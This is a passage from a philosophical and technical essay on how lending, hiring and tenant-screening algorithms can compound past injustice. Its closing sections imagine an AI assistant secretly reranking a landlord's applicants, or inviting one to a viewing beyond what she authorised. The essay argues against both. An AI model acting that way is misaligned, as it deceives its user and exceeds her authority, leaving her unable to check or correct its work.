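Those results are closer to a limit on what is possible than a forecast, because Dai and colleagues changed decisions directly, whether or not ordinary training could produce a model that makes them. A model can also be more discriminatory with new applicants than it appears on the available data. Partly for this reason, Laufer and Raghavan (2024) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a purely numerical definition is inadequate and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness.

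*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that organisations with few resources compare different families of model before fine-tuning any of them.

### A penalty during training

Training normally adjusts a model to make its total error as small as possible. A developer can add a penalty, so that training minimises

Σ L(yᵢ, πᵢ) + μ × |average π in group A − average π in group B|

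Here πᵢ is the predicted probability that applicant *i* will repay, yᵢ is whether they did, and L is the error, which grows as the prediction gets further from what happened. The weight μ (mu) determines how much accuracy the developer will give up to narrow the gap, and when it is zero, training proceeds as usual.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, tried this on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, predicting whether lenders had approved them. The penalty closed a gap of about 20 percentage points in average predicted approval, with only a small loss of performance, partly because only 5.2 per cent of the applicants were Black. Samad and colleagues, most of whom work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, report that a related method cut racial disparities in loan approvals by 13 per cent and borrowing costs for Black and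 Hispanic applicants by 20 per cent without reducing accuracy.

The penalty above concerns group averages, but a developer could write one for compounding:

Σ L(yᵢ, πᵢ) + λ × Σ qᵢhᵢ(1 − πᵢ)

This penalises low predictions about people whose disadvantage probably stems from injustice, in proportion to the harm that a refusal would do them.

Both penalties can distort the prediction. Suppose a man has a 60 per cent chance of repaying, but the penalised model estimates 70 per cent. With the figures used for Darnell, a loan is worth $2,250 to a borrower who repays and costs one who defaults $4,000, so this man would lose $250 on average. At 70 per cent, he would appear to gain. A penalty meant to help him could therefore lead the lender to make a loan that hurts him.

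### Separating prediction from decision

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a preference for fairness should change how people use a system's predictions, but not how the system makes them. Suppose a college cares both about how well its students do and about how many come from a disadvantaged group. However many it admits from each group, it will want the ones who are likely to do best, so it needs the most accurate ranking it can get within each group. If it cares more about the disadvantaged group, it can admit more of its members by setting a different threshold for them.

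Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) extend the argument to biased data in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. They say a planner who builds the algorithm would train it the same way even if they wanted more equity, because biased data are still worth using as long as they contain some information.

The argument concerns groups, but something similar works for compounding. Darnell's lender can predict repayment as accurately as possible, estimate *q* separately, and combine the two only when it decides. With the earlier figures, it should approve anyone for whom

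1,000p − 5,000(1 − p) + λq × [2,250p − 4,000(1 − p)] ≥ 0

The first part is the lender's expected profit, and the part in square brackets is the borrower's expected gain. If λ is 1, the lowest acceptable probability of repayment is 81.5 per cent when *q* is 0.1 and 74.0 per cent when *q* is 0.9. Of two applicants who are each 78 per cent likely to repay, the lender would approve only the one whose disadvantage very probably stems from injustice, and it would expect to lose $320 on that loan. The model's accuracy doesn't change, and the lender's accounts show the cost.

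This seems to be the best general design for acting on Hellman's reason, because the lender needs an accurate *p* to know whether a loan would help the borrower at all. But it doesn't help the lender decide what to predict. The hospital that ranked patients by cost needed a different target, and moving its threshold would still have left sicker patients ranked below healthier ones. Biased data is also harder to handle in practice than the argument suggests. If a court knows how far the patrols have inflated Eastside's arrests, it can allow for that, but otherwise it may set its threshold in the wrong place.

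The lender also still counts Darnell's low salary against him, then makes an allowance for it. Someone who objects to any use of the results of a wrong will prefer to remove salary as an input, even if that makes the system less accurate.

### Correcting the data

A more ambitious method changes the records to what they would have been without the injustice. *What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann et al., 2022) describes a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which race and other protected traits have no effect on the outcome or on the features that lead to it. Unlike counterfactual fairness, which changes Darnell's race and leaves the world as it is, this method keeps his race the same and estimates what his record would be in that other world.

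Leininger and colleagues tested two ways of estimating such a world. One, called *warping*, finds a person's rank within their own group and gives them the value at that rank in the other group. A Black applicant with more debt than 60 per cent of Black applicants gets the debt of a white applicant with more debt than 60 per cent of white applicants. Models trained on the corrected Wisconsin data had a gap in predicted approvals of about 1 percentage point, instead of 19. Their chance of ranking an approved application above a refused one was about 71 per cent, almost the same as before.

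This doesn't mean that the correction had no drawbacks, because the researchers checked the corrected models against corrected outcomes, and Darnell has to make his payments out of his actual salary. The Wisconsin data also recorded only whether lenders approved the applications, so the experiment can't show how many of the extra borrowers would have repaid. The correction depends on an assumed causal diagram, and in its simplest form it removes every effect of race, including any that didn't come from an injustice.

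Warping can also run in the other direction, by lowering white applicants' values to the corresponding values for Black applicants. Both corrections remove the effect of race equally well and do equally well on a measure of the gap between groups, but the second leaves Darnell with the same record and the same refusal.

### Sending cases to a person

A system can also refer difficult cases to a loan officer, who can improve the estimate of *q* by asking about the applicant's history. If λ is 1, the lowest acceptable probability of repayment is 83.3 per cent for an applicant with a *q* of 0 and 73.5 per cent for one with a *q* of 1. Only applicants between these two figures need a review, because the lender would approve anyone above that range and reject anyone below it, whatever their *q*. If 800 of 10,000 applicants fall within the range and each review takes half an hour, the lender needs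 400 hours of staff time.

Reviewers may be too busy to do more than confirm the score. They may also use their discretion against the people it should help, as in bail hearings. The lender should therefore compare their decisions with those the system would have made alone.

### Compounding and group gaps

Almost all the published results above measure gaps between groups, and a smaller gap isn't the same as less compounding. Suppose a chain of bookshops narrowly rejects 100 applicants because of their arithmetic. Forty are Black, 30 of whom went to underfunded schools, and 60 are white, 15 of whom went to such schools. Assume that everyone from these schools would have passed with better teaching, and that the chain can hire 20 more people.

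A hiring policy meant to narrow the racial gap will select 20 Black applicants, about 15 of whom went to underfunded schools. A policy meant to avoid compounding injustice will select 20 of the 45 applicants who went to those schools, about 13 of them Black and 7 white. The second policy prevents more compounding but narrows the gap less.

| Form | What it usually reduces | What it would need to reduce compounding |
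|---|---|---|
| Removing inputs | Reliance on one feature | Evidence that the feature reflects injustice and that no other feature replaces it |
| Searching among models | The gap between groups | A score for each model based on whom it rejects and why they fell short |
| Penalty during training | The gap between groups | An estimate of *q* and *h* for everyone in the training data |
| Separate threshold | The gap between groups | An estimate of *q* and *h* for each applicant |
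| Correcting data | All effects of a protected trait | A diagram that removes only the effects of injustice |
| Sending cases to a person | Depends on the reviewer | Instructions to look for the causes of a low score |

The group versions are popular partly because they need much less information. A developer can calculate a gap from a spreadsheet, but needs evidence about the past to estimate *q*. When that evidence shows that most of a group's disadvantage comes from injustice, the gap may be a reasonable substitute for *q*. Eidelson wouldn't regard it as a substitute, because his main concern is the pattern itself. A designer who wants to act on both reasons should measure both the gap and *q*, since improving one can leave the other unchanged.

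### Reform beyond the model

All six forms take the decision itself for granted. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) considers this the main mistake in research on fair algorithms. Even a perfectly accurate risk assessment would lead courts to jail Black defendants before trial at a higher rate, because unjust conditions have raised their average risk. Green argues that adopting such a tool can also make detention look like the natural response to risk, which makes alternatives harder to achieve.

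Green proposes that reformers first find out what inequality lies behind a decision, then consider how to change it, and only then ask whether an algorithm would help. One kind of change, such as better schools and affordable housing, happens before the decision and would reduce the differences that a score picks up. The other kind makes a bad score less damaging. Green reports that several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking to detain people accused of misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have observed no increase in reoffending. Algorithms can help with such reforms. Several states use them to clear criminal records faster.

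A single employer can use Green's approach too. The bookshop could buy a till that works out the change, or give new staff a two-week arithmetic course. Aliyah's test result would then matter much less, and the shop wouldn't have to choose between her interests and its own. Changes like these are better than any value of λ, and a designer should look for them before adjusting a model.

But some decisions can't wait for them. Darnell's lender has to answer him this month and can't end discrimination by employers. Hellman's principle is meant for such decisions. Green also accepts that mathematical tests of fairness are useful where neither the differences between people nor the consequences of the decision reflect a social hierarchy, though he thinks this will seldom be true of high-stakes decisions.

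### Whether the changes are positive action

*Positive action*, or affirmative action in the United States, covers measures to redress past discrimination, from targeted advertising to quotas. European law permits it but strictly limits preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), a German employer chose a woman over an equally qualified man for a post as section manager, under a policy of preferring women where they were under-represented. The European Court of Justice ruled against the policy because it gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar policy with a *saving clause*, which let the employer choose the man if his individual circumstances justified it. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a policy that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

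Weerts and colleagues conclude that a lower threshold for one group looks much like a quota. It might be lawful as a tie-breaker, for example if an employer treated scores within 0.05 of each other as equal, but only if someone properly reviewed each case and the preference was proportionate. A threshold applied automatically would probably not meet these conditions.

Their main argument is that many changes to algorithms aren't positive action. Calling a correction a preference assumes that the data, the model and the decision rule were neutral beforehand, and often they weren't. If managers underrated women in their reviews, adjusting for this prevents discrimination and gives women no special advantage. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view when the dating app Breeze asked whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users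 as often as others. The Institute replied that this wouldn't be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to take measures.

This argument is strongest for accuracy-affecting injustice and weaker for Aliyah, whose test result is right. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that employers may be able to justify rules that reproduce educational inequality, even where past discrimination helped cause it, and that measures against accurately recorded inequality can sometimes count as positive action. But they argue that it is a mistake to treat the present distribution as the neutral starting point. Courts would have to change their approach considerably to accept this, but they could accept the point about biased reviews fairly easily.

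A threshold based on *q* may avoid part of the problem. If the bookshop makes an allowance for everyone who went to an underfunded school, whatever their race or sex, it gives no preference on a protected ground.

In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on college admissions has made race-based preferences much riskier. Dai and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about how far developers may use protected traits to reduce disparities. Weerts and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that using a trait in training may be lawful if the finished model doesn't use it to make decisions. Searching among models trained without race is probably legally safer still, but it reduced disparities less in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

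### What a designer should record

Whichever form a designer chooses, someone will later need to check it, perhaps a court or an applicant who wants to know why she was rejected. The organisation should record the injustice it considered, the evidence that this injustice affects these applicants, the weight it gave the injustice, and who approved that weight, because a statement such as "We reduced bias" is too vague to check.

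The bookshop chain might write that the state underfunded schools in eleven named districts between 2008 and 2021. As evidence, it could cite the state's budgets and a study of pupils' test results, from which it estimates a *q* of 0.7 for applicants from those schools who fail by five points or fewer. It would then give its value of λ, how much that changes the pass mark, and how many more mistakes it expects at the till. It should also list the alternatives it tried, including the arithmetic course.

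An organisation that doesn't state a weight still applies one implicitly. Hays and colleagues show how an outsider can estimate it from when a developer stopped training new models. If one more model would have cost a cent to train and could have been expected to narrow the gap between groups by a percentage point, a developer who stopped there valued that reduction at less than a cent. Their method also lets a developer show, at a chosen confidence level such as 95 per cent, that further retraining would have achieved very little. This result covers only the measure the developer chose, so if that was the gap between groups, it doesn't show whether the system compounds historical injustice.

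The data scientist who builds the model shouldn't choose λ alone, because λ determines how much the chain will give up for people the state has wronged. The chain's board could approve it after hearing from shop managers and people who went to the schools, and set a date for reviewing it. If the state has funded the schools properly since 2021, each year's school-leavers will have spent less time in underfunded classrooms than the previous year's, and the chain will have to lower its estimate of *q* for them.

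## Whether a general-purpose AI should weigh it on its own judgement

The board of a bookshop chain can decide how much weight to give past injustice before anyone trains a model, but a general-purpose assistant often has to respond without such a decision. Suppose Darnell, who couldn't get a mortgage, applies to rent a flat for $900 a month. The landlord, Helen, has twelve applicants and time to meet three. She pastes their applications into an AI assistant and asks which three to invite, adding that she likes tenants to earn at least three times the rent, or $32,400 a year.

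Darnell earns $31,000 and has paid a similar rent on time for six years. He has attached a court judgment that found a former employer underpaid its Black staff, and he explains that his current employer based his salary on his old one. Without discrimination, he would earn about $37,000 and easily meet Helen's standard. Helen hasn't told the assistant what to do about past injustice, and may never have thought about it.

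The table shows four policies the assistant could follow.

| Policy | If Helen's income standard is a strict rule | If it is only a preference | What Helen learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the injustice | Leaves Darnell out | Ranks him on income, credit and rent record | Nothing about why his income is low |
| Tell Helen | Leaves him out, but notes that he misses by $1,400 and why | Gives the same ranking, with the same note | The facts, which she can use or disregard |
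| Weigh it openly | Leaves him out, because the rule allows no exceptions | May put him ahead of an otherwise equal applicant | The reason, and how it changed the list |
| Act on it unasked | Puts him on the list anyway | Moves him up as far as it thinks right | Often nothing |

One argument for ignoring the matter is that Helen applies the same standard to everyone. Fairness sometimes means treating people alike although they differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airports, which screen every passenger's bags even though some passengers are more likely to carry something dangerous. But screening delays each passenger by a few minutes, while the income standard denies some applicants a home and doesn't burden the others at all. Helen would also probably like to know that her standard excludes someone who has paid a similar rent for six years.

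### What the developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, publish the principles they want their models to follow. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and list many values for Claude to weigh when they conflict, including people's autonomy, the protection of vulnerable groups and "equal and fair treatment of all individuals".

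They also list factors that give a possible harm more weight, such as its probability, its severity, the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. The list doesn't include how those people became vulnerable, so it would give Claude a reason to care that Darnell is badly off, much as prioritarian regard does, but no additional reason to care that somebody wronged him.

Under Anthropic's most explicit rule on discrimination, a business that builds a product on Claude can't make it discriminate illegally against the product's users. In the example the user is Helen, so Darnell's protection has to come from the more general instruction to avoid harming third parties. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people.

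The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a fairness rule that users and businesses can't switch off. Under this rule, a model that helps someone make a decision should consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details, and show no preference based on protected traits unless the law or the context requires it. In one example, a user submits the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem twice, once under the name Mike and once under Maria, and the model should give both the same mark.

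Under this rule, the assistant clearly can't use Darnell's Black-sounding name as a reason to move him up. The rule is less clear on whether it may move him up because of the court judgment. The judgment could count as relevant context, and an applicant of any race could produce a similar one. But Helen asked for good tenants, and someone could reasonably say that the cause of a low income is irrelevant to whether a tenant will pay.

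Another of OpenAI's examples is closer to telling Helen. A user asks for average scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, by ethnicity and parents' education. The model should give the figures, and the sample answer adds that unequal access to good schools is among the factors that influence the scores.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's guidance on fairness, harm and independent action mentions compounding an injustice. Both are much more definite about acting unasked. OpenAI forbids its models to enforce morality and requires an agent to stay within the limits it has agreed with the user, even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues hold Claude to a higher standard when it does something nobody asked for, and they generally want it to raise concerns or decline a task rather than intervene on its own.

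The companies also want their models to be restrained about contested values. OpenAI wants its models to normally answer moral questions by explaining the considerations without taking a side, although they should plainly condemn slavery and genocide. If a user asks about affirmative action, the model should give the arguments for and against. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, and considers it a failure when Claude lectures people who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

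Askell and colleagues suggest imagining two reporters, one writing about harm done by AI assistants and the other about preachy ones. The first might write about an assistant that silently helped thousands of landlords turn away people whose employers had cheated them. The second might write about a landlord who wanted help with twelve forms and received an essay on racism instead. Neither would be likely to write about an assistant that added one sentence about Darnell's near miss.

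A model may not follow its developer's published principles. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its own, and researchers have begun to test how well models follow their developers' specifications, for example in *SpecEval* (2025).

### How evenly models treat people now

A model that gives some applicants extra weight has to pick the right ones, so it matters how evenly models already treat people. The 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable racial differences in hiring, medical triage or lending.

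Earlier tests found differences by race and gender in both directions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied hiring decisions by several leading models. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to be selective, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that match CVs to job descriptions. Those models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1 per cent of tests, and women's names in only 11.1 per cent.

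In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 2 on 70 kinds of decision. Without corrective instructions, in some settings it favoured some groups and disfavoured others. Careful prompting greatly reduced both effects.

A model can favour Black candidates without acting on Hellman's reason. The researchers varied who the candidate appeared to be and kept the qualifications the same, so such a model would favour Eidelson's wealthy immigrant as readily as Darnell. To test for a concern about compounding, researchers would have to keep the name the same and vary the cause of the low income. In one version, a court has found that an employer underpaid the applicant, and in another, the applicant cut his hours to spend more time painting. They could then check whether his rank changes and whether the model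 discloses the reason.

Karvonen and Marks's result is also a warning for developers considering including the principle. If a company description can change how a model treats race, an instruction to weigh past injustice may work as intended in a simple test but not in Helen's prompt.

### Scale and identical refusals

Human landlords and their clerks differ in what they overlook and what they forgive. If Darnell applies to ten landlords who each independently have a 60 per cent chance of refusing him, the chance that all ten refuse is about 0.6 per cent (0.6 to the tenth power). If all ten instead rely on one assistant that judges his file the same way each time, the chance that all ten refuse is 60 per cent.

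Kathleen Creel and Hellman call this *systemic exclusion*. According to Jain and colleagues, Creel and Hellman argue that at scale it is unfair to the people excluded, even if the decisions are accurate overall. Jain and colleagues list approval by tenant-screening algorithms among the bottlenecks people must pass through to find housing.

A general-purpose assistant probably ranks applicants less uniformly across landlords than a single company's tenant score does, because landlords write different instructions and the order in which applicants are listed can affect the ranking. But many landlords will give only vague instructions, and the model will then apply the same defaults to whatever they leave out.

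Identical refusals matter to Hellman's principle because they can increase the harm each one does. If nine other landlords might accept Darnell, Helen's refusal may only mean another weekend of searching for him. If all nine will also be advised to refuse him, her refusal helps leave him without a home. That makes *h* larger in the formula λqh, which strengthens the reason against refusing him. Neither Helen nor her assistant can see how many other landlords are getting the same advice, but the developer can at least estimate it. Scale therefore gives the developer a strong reason to choose the assistant's defaults carefully.

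However, scale doesn't clearly favour a default that gives weight to past injustice. Askell and colleagues point out that an AI system's mistakes can be repeated across many conversations and may be harder to correct than one person's. A model that wrongly identified the victims of injustice would repeat that error for thousands of landlords. The assistant could also reduce identical refusals without considering the past, for example by asking each landlord what matters most to her, so that one list favours a long rent record and another favours income.

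Askell and colleagues recommend imagining the same message coming from 1,000 different users, because Claude's responses are more like policies than single choices. If 1,000 landlords each paste in a list like Helen's, perhaps 50 of the lists include someone who narrowly misses a standard and has documents showing that an injustice explains why. If the assistant mentioned only such cases, it would add a short note to 50 responses and leave the other 950 unchanged. If it instead speculated about injustice from names and postcodes, it would burden nearly all 1,000 landlords with guesses, many of them wrong.

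### Patterns no clerk would see

An assistant can also find connections that a person reading one file at a time would miss. Suppose a property company uses an agent to screen 4,000 rental applications. The agent finds that sixty applicants with an eviction case on their records had lived in the same two buildings. Court files show that the owner tried to evict every tenant who complained about the heating, and that judges dismissed the cases. A clerk would probably have assumed that the sixty were bad tenants and missed the connection between them.

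The company has its own reason to want this information, because the dismissed cases are weak evidence of who pays rent. To that extent the injustice is accuracy-affecting, and the company needs no new moral principle to correct it. But some of the sixty may have moved out in a hurry, lost their deposits and fallen behind on other bills. Those debts are real even though the eviction cases had no merit, and under Hellman's principle the company has a reason to hesitate before counting them against the tenants.

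The same ability can produce false patterns. Sixty people from two buildings may have something else in common, and an agent often can't telephone the court or ask a colleague to find out. Askell and colleagues say Claude should be cautious about acting alone because it may have limited context, struggle to check claims or be deliberately deceived. They add that a series of plausible steps can lead to a harmful conclusion, as could happen when an agent moves from a postcode to a redlining map and then to one applicant's debts.

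Applicants would also adapt. Suppose five in every hundred have suffered pay discrimination and mention it. If word spreads that assistants favour applicants who mention it, another twenty might falsely claim the same. The probability that such a claim is true would then fall from 100 to 20 per cent, and the honest applicants would lose most of the benefit. Landlords already deal with a similar problem by asking for payslips, and an assistant could give little weight to claims without documents. This would protect Darnell, who has a court judgment, but not the many people who suffered discrimination and never sued.

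### Who gave the developer a mandate

Philosophers disagree about whether Hellman's reason exists, and many landlords would reject it. A company that trained a widely used assistant to act on it would spread one side of an unresolved argument, though nobody chose the company to settle it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar point about morality in general. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

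A defender can reply that every default involves moral choices. If Helen asks for the three best applicants, the assistant has to decide what "best" means. If it considers only income and credit history, it gives past injustice a weight of zero. OpenAI accepts that making a model "helpful and safe" involves value judgements that intelligence alone can't settle. But the defender's reply supports only defaults that users can see and change, and it doesn't show that the default weight should be above zero.

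Telling Helen avoids much of the difficulty, because she can use the information whatever her view of Hellman's principle. She might care that Darnell is badly off, or that he was wronged, or only that he has always paid his rent. Each is a reason to meet him, so the assistant needn't decide which is correct.

The assistant is still directing Helen's sympathy if it points out Darnell's court judgment but not that another applicant's income fell while she was nursing her father. Both companies treat selective emphasis as a way to mislead or steer people. The best answer is probably a broader rule under which the assistant mentions any specific, documented fact that explains a near miss, whether the cause was discrimination, illness or a flood. The assistant then takes no side between Hellman and her critics, and Helen decides whether an injustice should count for more than bad luck.

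### Hidden adjustments

If the assistant quietly treats Darnell's income as $37,000 and tells Helen that he meets her standard, it is lying to her. If it only moves him from fifth place to third and presents the list as an ordinary ranking, it says nothing false, but it still leads her to believe that the list reflects what she asked for. By default, OpenAI prohibits a model from covertly pursuing a goal in a way that materially affects its answers. Anthropic wants Claude to have no hidden agendas and create no false impressions.

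A policy of secretly adjusting rankings would give every landlord a reason to distrust the assistant, including those who would have listened to an honest note. They could switch to a tool that applies the income rule mechanically, and Darnell would then be worse off than if the assistant had been honest. Deceiving Helen might be defensible if it happened only once. One could argue that Darnell needs a home more than she needs to know how the assistant made the list, and that if she would have ignored a note, only a hidden adjustment would have helped him.

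The adjustment would also expose Helen to a risk she hasn't agreed to. The risk that Darnell will miss a payment may be small, but Helen might have her own mortgage to pay. If the adjustment is hidden, she also can't correct the assistant when it has misread the judgment or confused Darnell with someone of the same name.

An agent could invite Darnell to a viewing without asking Helen, and then tell her. This is more honest than hiding it, but it still exceeds what she authorised, and she can't easily withdraw the invitation. If she has time for a fourth viewing, the agent could instead ask whether she would like to add him. That gives Darnell nearly the same chance, and takes half an hour of Helen's time if she agrees.

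### Governments that demand neutrality

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and includes the concept of systemic racism under that heading. Developers may not intentionally build ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to update their procurement policies by March 2026.

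The order covers what federal agencies buy, so it doesn't restrict Helen. It could still influence the assistant she uses, because a developer may not want to maintain separate models for the government and everyone else. The order would obviously apply to a hidden weight for past injustice. But an official who asks a model to consider past discrimination has prompted that judgement, and a note reporting what a court decided is a statement of fact. The order therefore seems to allow a model to tell users about past injustice and to weigh it when they ask, although an agency might interpret it more strictly.

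Other governments may require something different. Under New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, a landlord has reason to want a warning if her income standard excludes one group much more often than another. A developer can meet both demands more easily by keeping its default modest and letting users change it openly than by giving past injustice a fixed weight everywhere. Government requirements affect whether a developer can have its AI weigh past injustice without losing customers, but they don't settle whether there is a reason to weigh it.

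### Whether a machine can be complicit

On Hellman's view, anyone who compounds an injustice bears some responsibility for the added harm. Helen could bear that responsibility, but it is less clear whether her assistant could.

If a reason is whatever a decision is based on, the assistant meets the involvement condition, because Darnell's low income lowers his place on its list. But so does a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by income, and nobody thinks a spreadsheet is complicit in pay discrimination. To be complicit, the assistant would also have to be capable of moral responsibility. Askell and colleagues write about Claude's "virtue" and "wisdom", and want it to refuse some requests as a conscientious objector. But they say they use such words partly because they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, so we can't infer from those words that Claude is morally responsible.

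If the assistant isn't responsible, the reason must apply to the people who make and use it. The philosophers Lazar and Stone take a similar view of a related problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that people who endorse a model that works less well for a disadvantaged group reinforce unjust structures, especially if past injustice explains why it works less well.

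Whoever has the relevant knowledge may not be someone who can be responsible for acting on it. The developer chose the defaults but has never heard of Darnell. Helen makes the decision, but she may not open the attachments to twelve applications. The assistant has processed the judgment, but by assumption it can't be responsible for anything. Each person involved could then say, with some justification, that they didn't know they were compounding an injustice. If the assistant tells Helen about the judgment, the information reaches someone who can be responsible for acting on it. This is a better argument for telling her than any claim about the assistant's own conscience. The developer can also be held responsible for whether its model mentions such cases, since it can foresee them and decide how the model handles them.

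If the assistant is a moral agent after all, its position would resemble that of an employee at a letting agency. Askell and colleagues think that causing harm directly is generally worse than helping someone else who freely causes it, and they compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who taught the burglar to pick locks. An assistant that drafts a list for Helen would be more like the locksmith who taught the burglar, and an agent that sends the refusals itself would be more like the one who broke in. An employee who thought the income rule unfair could tell Helen so, or in a serious case decline to apply it, but few people would want the employee to alter the list in secret.

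Hellman's principle wouldn't support that either, because it includes no duty to prevent other people from compounding injustice. An assistant that overrides Helen to stop her from compounding the discrimination against Darnell needs a further duty to justify intervening, like the one Hellman thinks bystanders sometimes have. The principle could at most give the assistant a reason not to take part.

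### How to tell the user

Telling Helen could hurt Darnell, because she might decide that a man who joined a case against his employer would be quick to sue his landlord. He took that risk by attaching the judgment, but other applicants may not have chosen to disclose anything. Suppose Amy has broken a lease and moved three times in two years to escape her abuser. An assistant might infer the abuse from her addresses and dates. If it told Helen, it would reveal something Amy kept private, and Helen might worry about a violent man coming to the building.

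The assistant can reduce these risks by commenting on the standard instead of the person. It could tell Helen that her income rule excludes two applicants who have each paid a similar rent for at least five years, and that a long record of payment may be better evidence than income. It would need to mention an injustice only if the applicant had raised it for Helen to consider. In Amy's case, it could suggest that Helen ask every applicant with a broken lease for an explanation, which would let Amy decide how much to say.

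A note also does no good if nobody reads it, which may happen if the property company with 4,000 applications has its agent send refusals overnight. Askell and colleagues want Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task where possible, as a surgeon with doubts should decline to operate rather than stop halfway. OpenAI wants agents and users to agree in advance on what the agent may do and when it must pause for approval.

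Before refusing anyone, the agent could therefore report that the income rule will exclude 900 applicants, 130 of whom have paid a similar rent on time for at least three years. It could ask whether the company wants a person to review those 130 files, which would take about 22 hours at ten minutes each. The company might agree and tell the reviewers to consider any documented injustice. If it declines and the rule is lawful, the agent should apply the rule as instructed, with the company responsible for the refusals. If the company instead told it to reject applicants with Black-sounding names, the agent should refuse, for reasons that don't depend on Hellman's principle.
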